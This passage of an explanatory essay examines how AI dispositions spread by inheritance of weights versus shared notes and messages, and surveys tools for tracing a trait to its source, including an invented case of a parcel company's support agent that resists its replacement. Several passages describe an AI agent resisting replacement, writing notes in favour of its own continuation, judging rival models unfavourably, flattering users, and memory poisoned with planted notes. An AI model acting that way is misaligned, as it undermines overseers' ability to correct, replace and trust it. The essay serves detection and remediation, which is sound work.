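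In the first case, the carriers are open-weight models on a public repository, so the individual is a set of weights. Each month, 95 per cent of them stay in use with the disposition intact. Developers make 0.2 descendants per carrier, and 80 per cent of these inherit the disposition. Each carrier's text also goes into the training of two unrelated models a month, with a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the disposition on each time. The number of carriers after a month is

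$$n' = 200\,(0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.005) = 200 \times 1.12 = 224.$$

In the second case, the carriers are deployed agents with their notes. Operators often clear the notes, so only 60 per cent of carriers keep the disposition for a month. Operators copy few of these agents, making 0.05 descendants per carrier, of which 80 per cent inherit the disposition. But each carrier exchanges messages with 12 non-carriers a month, and 4 per cent of these contacts pass it on:

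$$n' = 200\,(0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.8 + 12 \times 0.04) = 200 \times 1.12 = 224.$$

Counting carriers would not tell the two cases apart, because each would reach about 779 after a year if the rates stayed constant. But the vertical share is $0.16/0.17$, or 94 per cent, in the first case and $0.04/0.52$, or 8 per cent, in the second. The two cases therefore respond very differently to the same measures.

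| Measure | Open-weight models after one month | Agents with notes after one month |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 224 | 224 |
| No new descendant inherits the disposition | 192 | 216 |
| No contact passes the disposition on | 222 | 128 |

Removing the disposition from the weights before anyone makes descendants reverses the growth in the first case, and blocking transmission by message reverses it in the second. Each measure hardly affects the other case. Neither has to be perfect, because the number of carriers stops growing in the first case once at most 20 per cent of descendants inherit the disposition, and in the second once at most 3 per cent of contacts pass it on.

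The figures in the second case also depend on what counts as an individual. Suppose 20 of the agents that kept the disposition got a new model during the month but still had their old notes. If an individual is the agent with its notes, these 20 are survivors and the figures don't change. If a new model makes a new individual, 20 carriers have disappeared and 20 new ones have replaced them, so $s$ falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and new carriers add 0.10.

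The total is still 224, but the vertical share rises from 8 to 23 per cent if the replacements count as descendants, and falls to 6 per cent if they count as contacts. Two investigators could therefore agree on every event and still report quite different vertical shares for the same month.

### Does vertical transmission limit harm?

In biology, the mode of transmission also helps predict how much a parasite harms its host. A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring needs its host to survive and reproduce. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains that this should favour parasites that do little harm.

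The same reasoning applies to the number of carriers. Suppose that models without a disposition grow in number by 15 per cent a month, and models with it by only 10 per cent because developers find them slightly less useful. If the disposition spreads only by descent, the ratio of carriers to other models falls by 41 per cent in a year. If it also spreads by contact, the extra carriers could offset that decline.

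Experiments on viruses broadly support the prediction. In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) used a virus that weakens bacteria without killing them and can spread either way. They alternated periods when the virus could pass only to a bacterium's offspring with periods when it had to infect new hosts, and found a trade-off. The usual explanation is that a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host infects others more easily but harms the host more. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, vertical transmission led to a milder virus and more resistant plants.

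That resistance complicates the prediction. Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, modelled hosts and pathogens that evolve together. Let $\alpha$ be the extra death rate that infection causes, $\mu$ the natural death rate, $\gamma$ the rate of recovery, $b$ the birth rate of infected hosts, and $v$ the share of their offspring born infected. Let $k$ measure how much the pathogen gains in contact infections by doing more harm: a 1 per cent rise in $\alpha$ raises the infection rate by $k$ per cent. Their condition for the level of harm that serves the pathogen best then simplifies to

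$$\alpha = \frac{k}{1-k}\,(\mu + \gamma - vb).$$

With $k = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, $\alpha$ is 0.6 without vertical transmission and 0.3 if all offspring are born infected. This simple prediction holds as long as the hosts do not change.

But vertical transmission also more strongly favors hosts that recover faster, because an infected host now has infected offspring. A pathogen that will soon lose its host gains less by sparing it. If $\gamma$ rose to 0.9, $\alpha$ would be 0.7, which is higher than with no vertical transmission at all. In the full model, every stable outcome with complete vertical transmission was more harmful than the one without vertical transmission. The model could also lead to very mild infections, especially when harming the host did little to increase spread by contact or when the host population grew quickly.

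Biologists have not settled whether parasites that spread both vertically and horizontally evolve to be milder. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes theory in which they do, whichever route is more common, because vertical transmission becomes more important as infection spreads. *Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens* points out that recent models in which hosts also evolve give contrasting results.

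Another exception to the simple prediction is that a harmful parasite can persist by vertical transmission if it puts uninfected hosts at a disadvantage. Frozen Evolution's *Vertical transmission of parasites and virulence* gives the viruses behind the yeast killer factor as an example. An AI system could have a similar effect if its developer used it to judge candidate models. An assistant that values its own continued operation might give low marks to candidates that do not share its outlook, and the developer would then build fewer later models from them.

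### Harm to the carrier and harm to people

The biological argument concerns harm to the carrier. For an AI system, such harm is anything that makes operators less likely to keep or copy it. Harm to users may not have this effect. An assistant that flatters people may give them worse advice and still be more popular. Developers might then make more descendants from it, in which case vertical transmission would favour the harmful disposition.

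Some dispositions harm their carriers. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite strings of text that force a model to repeat them as soon as it reads them. These strings spread effectively, but an agent carrying one can no longer do its work. An operator would probably notice such an agent quickly, so even a horizontally transmitted disposition may spread further if it leaves its carrier useful.

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay on personas that spread between users and models, applies the theory to the harm personas do to people. It treats the pattern of information as the parasite and the persona as a symptom, so a persona may sincerely wish its user well while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm the user. The essay predicts fairly mild harm from personas that depend on a long relationship with one user, because they need that user to keep coming back. Personas that get users to post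 about them can do more harm without hindering their own spread, and personas that spread through training data can do the most. Once a user has uploaded the text, what happens to that user no longer affects the spread.

The essay's argument suggests that harm should be limited when a carrier, or a user, must keep functioning until the disposition has passed on. Vertical and horizontal are therefore not quite the right categories for predicting harm. For example, training data can carry a disposition from an old model to a new one, which looks roughly vertical or oblique, yet the transfer could continue even if the old model and its users disappeared.

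These are predictions, not findings. As a test, the essay predicts that personas will come to differ according to how they spread. If they still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The essay also lists reasons the analogy might fail: patterns of text can mix more freely than genes, language models can reason about how to spread an idea, and developers replace models within months.

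### Filters and developers' choices

Horizontal transmission can also improve what spreads, because a receiver can choose what to copy. An agent that reads a shared file of debugging tips can try each one and keep only those that help, much as a scientist adopts a rival's method after checking that it works. A fine-tuned model can't choose which of its parent's weights to inherit, just as a child can't choose its genes.

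The value of filtering notes depends on how good the filter is. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note before it entered the memory and reject any that looked adversarial. With the goal stated in the first agent's prompt, the share of runs in which the goal passed and led to action fell from 58 to 27 per cent. It fell by about 71 per cent (from 48 to 14 per cent) in the ten clearly harmful scenarios, and by about 41 per cent (from 68 to 40 per cent) in the ten where the action was wrong only in its particular setting.

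The filter did worse in the second group because those notes could pass for ordinary policies or lessons, and nothing in the text showed that the policy was mistaken. Such a filter also selects for notes that sound reasonable, whether or not they are, so over time a shared memory could fill with dispositions that sound reasonable. A receiver that judges by reputation has a similar weakness, since a bad source can imitate a trusted one.

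The strongest objection to the biological prediction is that AI systems do not reproduce as organisms do. Developers decide which models to copy, fine-tune and withdraw, and *Persona Parasitology* itself gives human control over training as a reason its predictions might fail. Animal breeding may be a better comparison. Inheritance did not protect flat-faced dogs from harm, because breeders preserved the flat faces that buyers liked even though they made it hard for the dogs to breathe.

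Developers also have a better opportunity to stop a harmful disposition when it passes vertically than when it passes horizontally. They can test a descendant before releasing it, and a single decision not to release it keeps the disposition out of every copy that would have followed. This works only if they test for the disposition before they make the copies. Messages and shared notes have no similar checkpoint unless an operator builds one, for example by screening notes or limiting which agents can write to each other.

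## Tracing a disposition back to its route

Suppose a parcel company finds that its support agent resists replacement. The company needs to know where this came from before it pays for a remedy. If it came from a note, the company can delete the note and would waste money by retraining the model. Deleting notes won't help for long if the cause is in the weights.

The company can run five tests, starting with the cheapest. The tests come from separate studies, and running them in this order is a proposal, not an established protocol.

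| Test | If the behaviour appears | If it doesn't | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the system with empty memory and neutral instructions | The weights are enough to produce it | The missing text was needed | Whether the weights also contribute when the text is there |
| 2. Put the same notes before a different model | The notes are enough to produce it | The first model's weights matter too, or the second model resists such notes | Who wrote the notes, and why |
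| 3. Test the parent and sibling models | In the parent, inheritance is likely; in siblings alone, shared training is | This system's own training is the likeliest cause | Whether the parent has it but doesn't show it, or parent and child learned it separately from similar text |
| 4. Examine the training data and the models that wrote them | The data could have taught it | Open teaching is unlikely | Hidden transfer, and whether the data had any effect |
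| 5. Retrain without the suspect data | Something else is enough to produce it | The data were needed | Which feature of the data mattered |

All five need the same fixed set of requests and enough runs. If a behaviour never appears in $n$ runs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because a behaviour with that rate would be absent from all $n$ runs with probability $(1-3/n)^n$, or about 5 per cent. After fifty runs without the behaviour, its rate could therefore still be about 6 per cent.

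### Notes and instructions

The first test removes both the notes and the usual instructions, so it is worth running the system with and without the notes under both the usual and the neutral instructions. For the memory to be empty, there must also be no saved files.

The neutral instructions should keep the format of the originals. In Vo and colleagues' owl experiment, removing a default system prompt hid a preference that was still in the weights. Similarly, in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), students trained on a teacher's written-out reasoning seldom named the teacher's favourite animal until the test question also asked for reasoning.

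The second test needs the different model without the notes as a baseline. If both models resist replacement when their memories are empty, they may have learned to do so from a common source rather than from the notes. Trying several models is also safer, since Das and colleagues found that some follow planted notes much less often than others.

Even if the notes clearly affect the agent's behaviour, the disposition may not have started with them, because an agent whose weights already dispose it to favour its own survival may have written them. The company can look up the session in which the agent wrote the earliest such note. It can also run fresh copies of the agent with empty memories on ordinary work to see whether they write similar notes.

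### Parents, siblings and tests of descent

If the parent model also resists replacement, the child probably inherited this behaviour, but the child could also have learned it independently from its fine-tuning data. Testing a sibling fine-tuned on different data helps separate these explanations. If an unrelated model of about the same age shows the behaviour to the same extent, widely shared web text becomes a plausible cause.

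All this assumes that the company knows which model is the parent. Records can be missing or false, so researchers have developed tests for whether one model descends from another.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one model descends from another, using only the models' answers. The test gives both models the same random sentence openings and counts how often they continue with the same word or word piece. It then checks whether the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than a set of control models does. Across two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the descents it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a parent, and independent models trained on similar data can look like parent and child, which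 is the common-cause error again.

Testing many candidates one by one makes false matches more likely. If a method wrongly flags 5 per cent of unrelated models, and its errors are independent, checking 50 such models gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one false match. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore compare all the candidates together. Their method repeatedly sets aside the closest candidate until the rest are about equally distant. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both in 96 per cent of cases and named 2.1 models on average. The models had at most 3 billion weights, so the error rates for much larger ones could differ.

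A tester who has both models' weights can use a better test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. Its false-positive rate doesn't depend on what either model trained on, so similar training data should not make unrelated models look related. The test identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. But two models derived from the same parent are also related, so a positive result doesn't show whether either model is the other's parent, or which one.

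### The training data and their authors

A search of the training data should cover more than the obvious words. Egan and colleagues had a lion-loving teacher model continue lists of human names, then used GPT-4.1 to remove hidden references to lions. It removed Lionel and Leo most often, and a search for "lion" would have missed Leo.

Text can look harmless and still pass on a trait, so Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where the data came from and testing the model that wrote it. The tester should use the system prompt that the model had at the time, since the trait may have come from that prompt. The tester should also check for related traits, because Zhao and Zhong found that a student often acquires a trait similar to its teacher's.

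Sometimes nobody knows which model wrote a student's training data. To identify the teacher, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much better the student predicts each candidate teacher's text than an earlier version of the student does. They tested this on 19 students they had trained themselves, with four candidates each, and the true teacher stood out significantly for all 19. The method assumes a single teacher.

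In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present SCOUT, a tool that traces a student model to its teacher using only the models' current answers. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts patterns of three to five parts of speech. It then looks for a candidate teacher whose patterns are unusually close to the student's, given how close the candidates are to one another. The researchers tested it on 12 public models, each made by further training a model that had been trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher for all 12, on each of four sets of prompts.

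On the same models, Rawat and colleagues' method also scored 12 out of 12 with mathematical prompts, but only 0 and 4 with two sets of conversational prompts. When the "earlier version" had already been trained on R1's text, the method got at most 3 right. These 12 models all had one teacher, however, and SCOUT may do worse where candidate teachers have learned from each other. SCOUT can also name no teacher, which means only that the current answers favour no candidate.

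Neither method shows that a disposition passed. A student can pick up a teacher's sentence patterns without its aims.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a tool for identifying a hidden trait from a teacher model's data, even when the text looks harmless. SALVE recovers a prompt that approximates the one that gave the teacher its trait. Even after the researchers mixed the teacher's data with unrelated data, SALVE identified the trait whenever the mixture was strong enough to change a student model.

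### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, a test for hidden transfer that, unlike most, doesn't require the tester to know what to look for. The tester collects datasets on several different tasks from one teacher and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each, changing that copy's weights by $\Delta_j$. The part of $\Delta_j$ that comes from learning task skills varies between tasks, but a trait that influences everything the teacher writes should contribute about the same change each time.

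STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary around it. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the copies differ.

In an invented example with three datasets, the trait's part of the change is 0.95, 1.10 and 0.95, and a skill's part is 2, 6 and 10. The skill's part is six times as large on average, but its variance is about 10.7, while the trait's is only 0.005. Dividing each part's average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely at the trait.

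The researchers tested STIFLE with Qwen2.5-7B, nine favourite animals and ten tasks. Eight of the tasks were new to tests of animal preferences, including commonsense reasoning, news summaries, and lists of names, minerals and colours. Hidden transfer occurred in all eight, but unevenly. With news summaries, a love of whales passed almost every time, while a love of giraffes never did.

For each task, they calculated $\hat{u}$ from the other nine and removed it from the student trained on that task:

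$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle \Delta, \hat{u}\rangle\,\hat{u}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the whole component. They report that some value between 0 and 1 suppressed the preference without harming performance on the task, although they had no performance measure for the coding task. They plot curves for each animal and task but give no overall success rate.

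Larger values of $\alpha$ reverse the component and exaggerate it. In the examples shown, at values between about 5 and 8, the model brought up the animal even when asked for the capital of France. A tester could discover an unknown trait this way. However, the model also named the animal when asked which one it liked least, so the test shows which animal the trait involves more clearly than whether the model likes or dislikes it.

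STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, and that direction could be a harmless stylistic habit. The experiments also favored STIFLE, because the same system prompt produced the trait in every dataset. Backdoors may break the assumption that the trait is consistent, and the researchers leave them to future work.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) is less optimistic about blocking, having found no block for traits tied to a single word that worked without knowledge of the trait. Egan and colleagues also advise testers to identify the trait first and then use a test for it to choose $\alpha$, which narrows the disagreement. Madl had more success with detection. An auditor with only the finished student and some neutral students for comparison ranked the trait among its top five words for all 32 students, and for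 80 per cent in a wider test.

### The weight lens

Amjith and colleagues introduced a tool that needs only the base model and one student's LoRA adapter. Their *weight lens* takes the direction $\hat{\tau}_w$ that stands for a word $w$ in the base model's internal activity, and measures how strongly the adapter's changes push along it:

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat{\tau}_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

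$\Delta W_m$ is the adapter's change to one matrix of weights. The word with the highest score is the lens's guess.

The lens was tested on 30 student models that had trained on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal or colour. When it ranked 12,688 English words for each student, the teacher's favourite came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For most of the other six, the top word was close to the right one, such as "kitten" instead of "cat". When it ranked only 30 animals or colours, the lens put the right one first for 25 students. Ranking the same options by the probability each student gave them as answers put the right one first for at most 17.

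Some word will rank highest even for a student with no trait, so the tester also needs neutral students for comparison. When the researchers compared each student's highest score with those of ten neutral students, the comparison almost perfectly separated students with a trait from those without one.

The lens did much worse with teachers that hated something. For their students, the top words included "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing was never in the top ten. Adding phrases such as "hate owl" to a short list of candidates put the right phrase first for 11 of 19 students. Resistance to replacement has no single word either, and nobody has tested whether a phrase would detect it. A high score also doesn't reveal the route, since open training on text about cats might produce a similar score.

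The same paper measured how much these students change generated images. When an owl student read the prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image, "A creature of the night." produced owls 7.9 percentage points more often. When a cat student read them, "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 points more often.

Favourite colours, patterns and art styles hardly affected the pictures. The student's training seems to shift every word of the prompt in a similar way, which can change the animal in the picture, while the colour of a dress depends mainly on the word "dress". Yet the lens ranked the right colour first for 14 of 15 colour students, so someone who checked only the pictures would have missed the trait.

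Students of a cat-hating teacher also drew more cats. When asked in text which animal they loved, they said cats 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. These students picked up the teacher's focus on cats but mostly not its hatred of them, so tests of the source and the receiver should cover both subject and attitude.

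### Retraining without the suspect data

Retraining takes the most work, because the developer has to go back to a version of the model that predates the suspect data. Leaving that data out also shortens the training and changes its subject matter, so replacing it with a neutral model's answers to the same prompts gives a better comparison.

A single retrained model is weak evidence because results can vary with the random seed. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate a teacher's data affected hidden transfer much more than the seed used in training. The developer should therefore generate the neutral replacement data several times and train a separate model on each version.

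If the behaviour persists after the suspect data is removed, that data may still have taught it. Two datasets might each be enough to teach the behaviour, so the developer would have to remove both to see a change. Fine-tuning a clean parent on the suspect data alone takes less compute. This test shows whether the data can produce the disposition, but not whether it did so in the original model.

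### An invented case

The parcel company's agent and all the figures in this case are invented. The company writes a set of requests for help with replacing the agent and counts a run as resistance if the agent recommends delay for no good reason. Each rate comes from 200 runs, except the last three, which come from 600 runs across three retrained models. From test 3 on, every system has an empty memory and neutral instructions.

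| Test | System | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Support agent as deployed | 62% |
| 1 | Notes, neutral instructions | 60% |
| 1 | No notes, usual instructions | 23% |
| 1 | No notes, neutral instructions | 22% |
| 2 | Unrelated model, no notes | 2% |
| 2 | Unrelated model, same notes | 31% |
| 3 | Parent model | 3% |
| 3 | Sales sibling, trained on conversations that staff wrote | 2% |
| 3 | Billing sibling, trained on the same model-written conversations as the support agent | 19% |
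| 4 | Older assistant that wrote those conversations | 35% |
| 5 | Parent retrained on all the conversations | 21% |
| 5 | Parent retrained without those that mention replacement | 12% |
| 5 | Parent retrained on a neutral model's conversations | 3% |

The instructions make no clear difference. The notes add almost 40 points, and they also affect an unrelated model. An investigator who blamed only the notes would miss that the agent still resists in 22 per cent of runs without them. With 200 runs the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so this rate is well above the unrelated model's 2 per cent.

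The company then gives 50 fresh copies of the agent, all with empty memories, a simulated week of support work. Nine write a note about the value of keeping the current agent, while none of 50 copies of the unrelated model do. The weights therefore produce such notes, and the notes strengthen the behaviour.

A weight-based test confirms that the support agent and its recorded parent are related. The parent and the sales sibling hardly resist replacement, but the billing sibling does. The support agent and the billing sibling were both trained on the same 20,000 conversations, which an older assistant wrote. Replacing software comes up in 140 of them, and in 90 of those the older assistant advises waiting. The older assistant also resists its own replacement, so it is a likely source of the disposition.

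Retraining the model on different conversations removes its resistance to being replaced, which shows that the original conversations matter. Deleting only the 140 obvious ones before retraining removes about half of the resistance. The rest must come from conversations that never mention replacement, either through faint clues or through hidden transfer.

To choose between these explanations, the company trains the unrelated model on the remaining 19,860 conversations. Its rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, which could be chance. Training it on the 140 obvious conversations raises the rate to 9 per cent, so this model can learn the disposition from obvious examples. The older assistant and the support agent share a base model, and hidden transfer is now the more likely explanation, although the unrelated model may be worse at picking up faint clues.

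### Which remedy fits which route

| Route | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Shared memory | Delete the note and every copy, summary or file that repeats it |
| Messages | Delete saved copies from all the agents at the same time, and warn agents about requests to pass things on |
| Copied weights or fine-tuning | Return to an earlier model without the disposition and retrain from there |
| Merging | Merge again without the parent that had it |
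| Distillation or openly suggestive text | Remove or replace the examples, then retrain from a model that never saw them |
| Hidden transfer | Replace the teacher's whole dataset with text from a different model family, then retrain in the same way |

Changing the training data does not fix a model that has already learned from them. Further fine-tuning on good examples takes fewer resources than going back to an earlier model, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Removing a direction from the weights, as STIFLE does, might serve as a stopgap while the developer retrains. When the fault is in a parent model, the developer also has to find the parent's other descendants, and Nikolić and colleagues propose this as one use of their test.

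The parcel company needs to retrain the model and clear its notes. If it only deletes the notes, resistance falls to about 23 per cent, then climbs again as the agent writes new ones. If it retrains the model on clean data but keeps the old notes, resistance falls only to 30 per cent, about the same as for the unrelated model with those notes. Retraining first and then starting the new model with an empty memory reduces resistance to 3 per cent, the same as the parent's rate.
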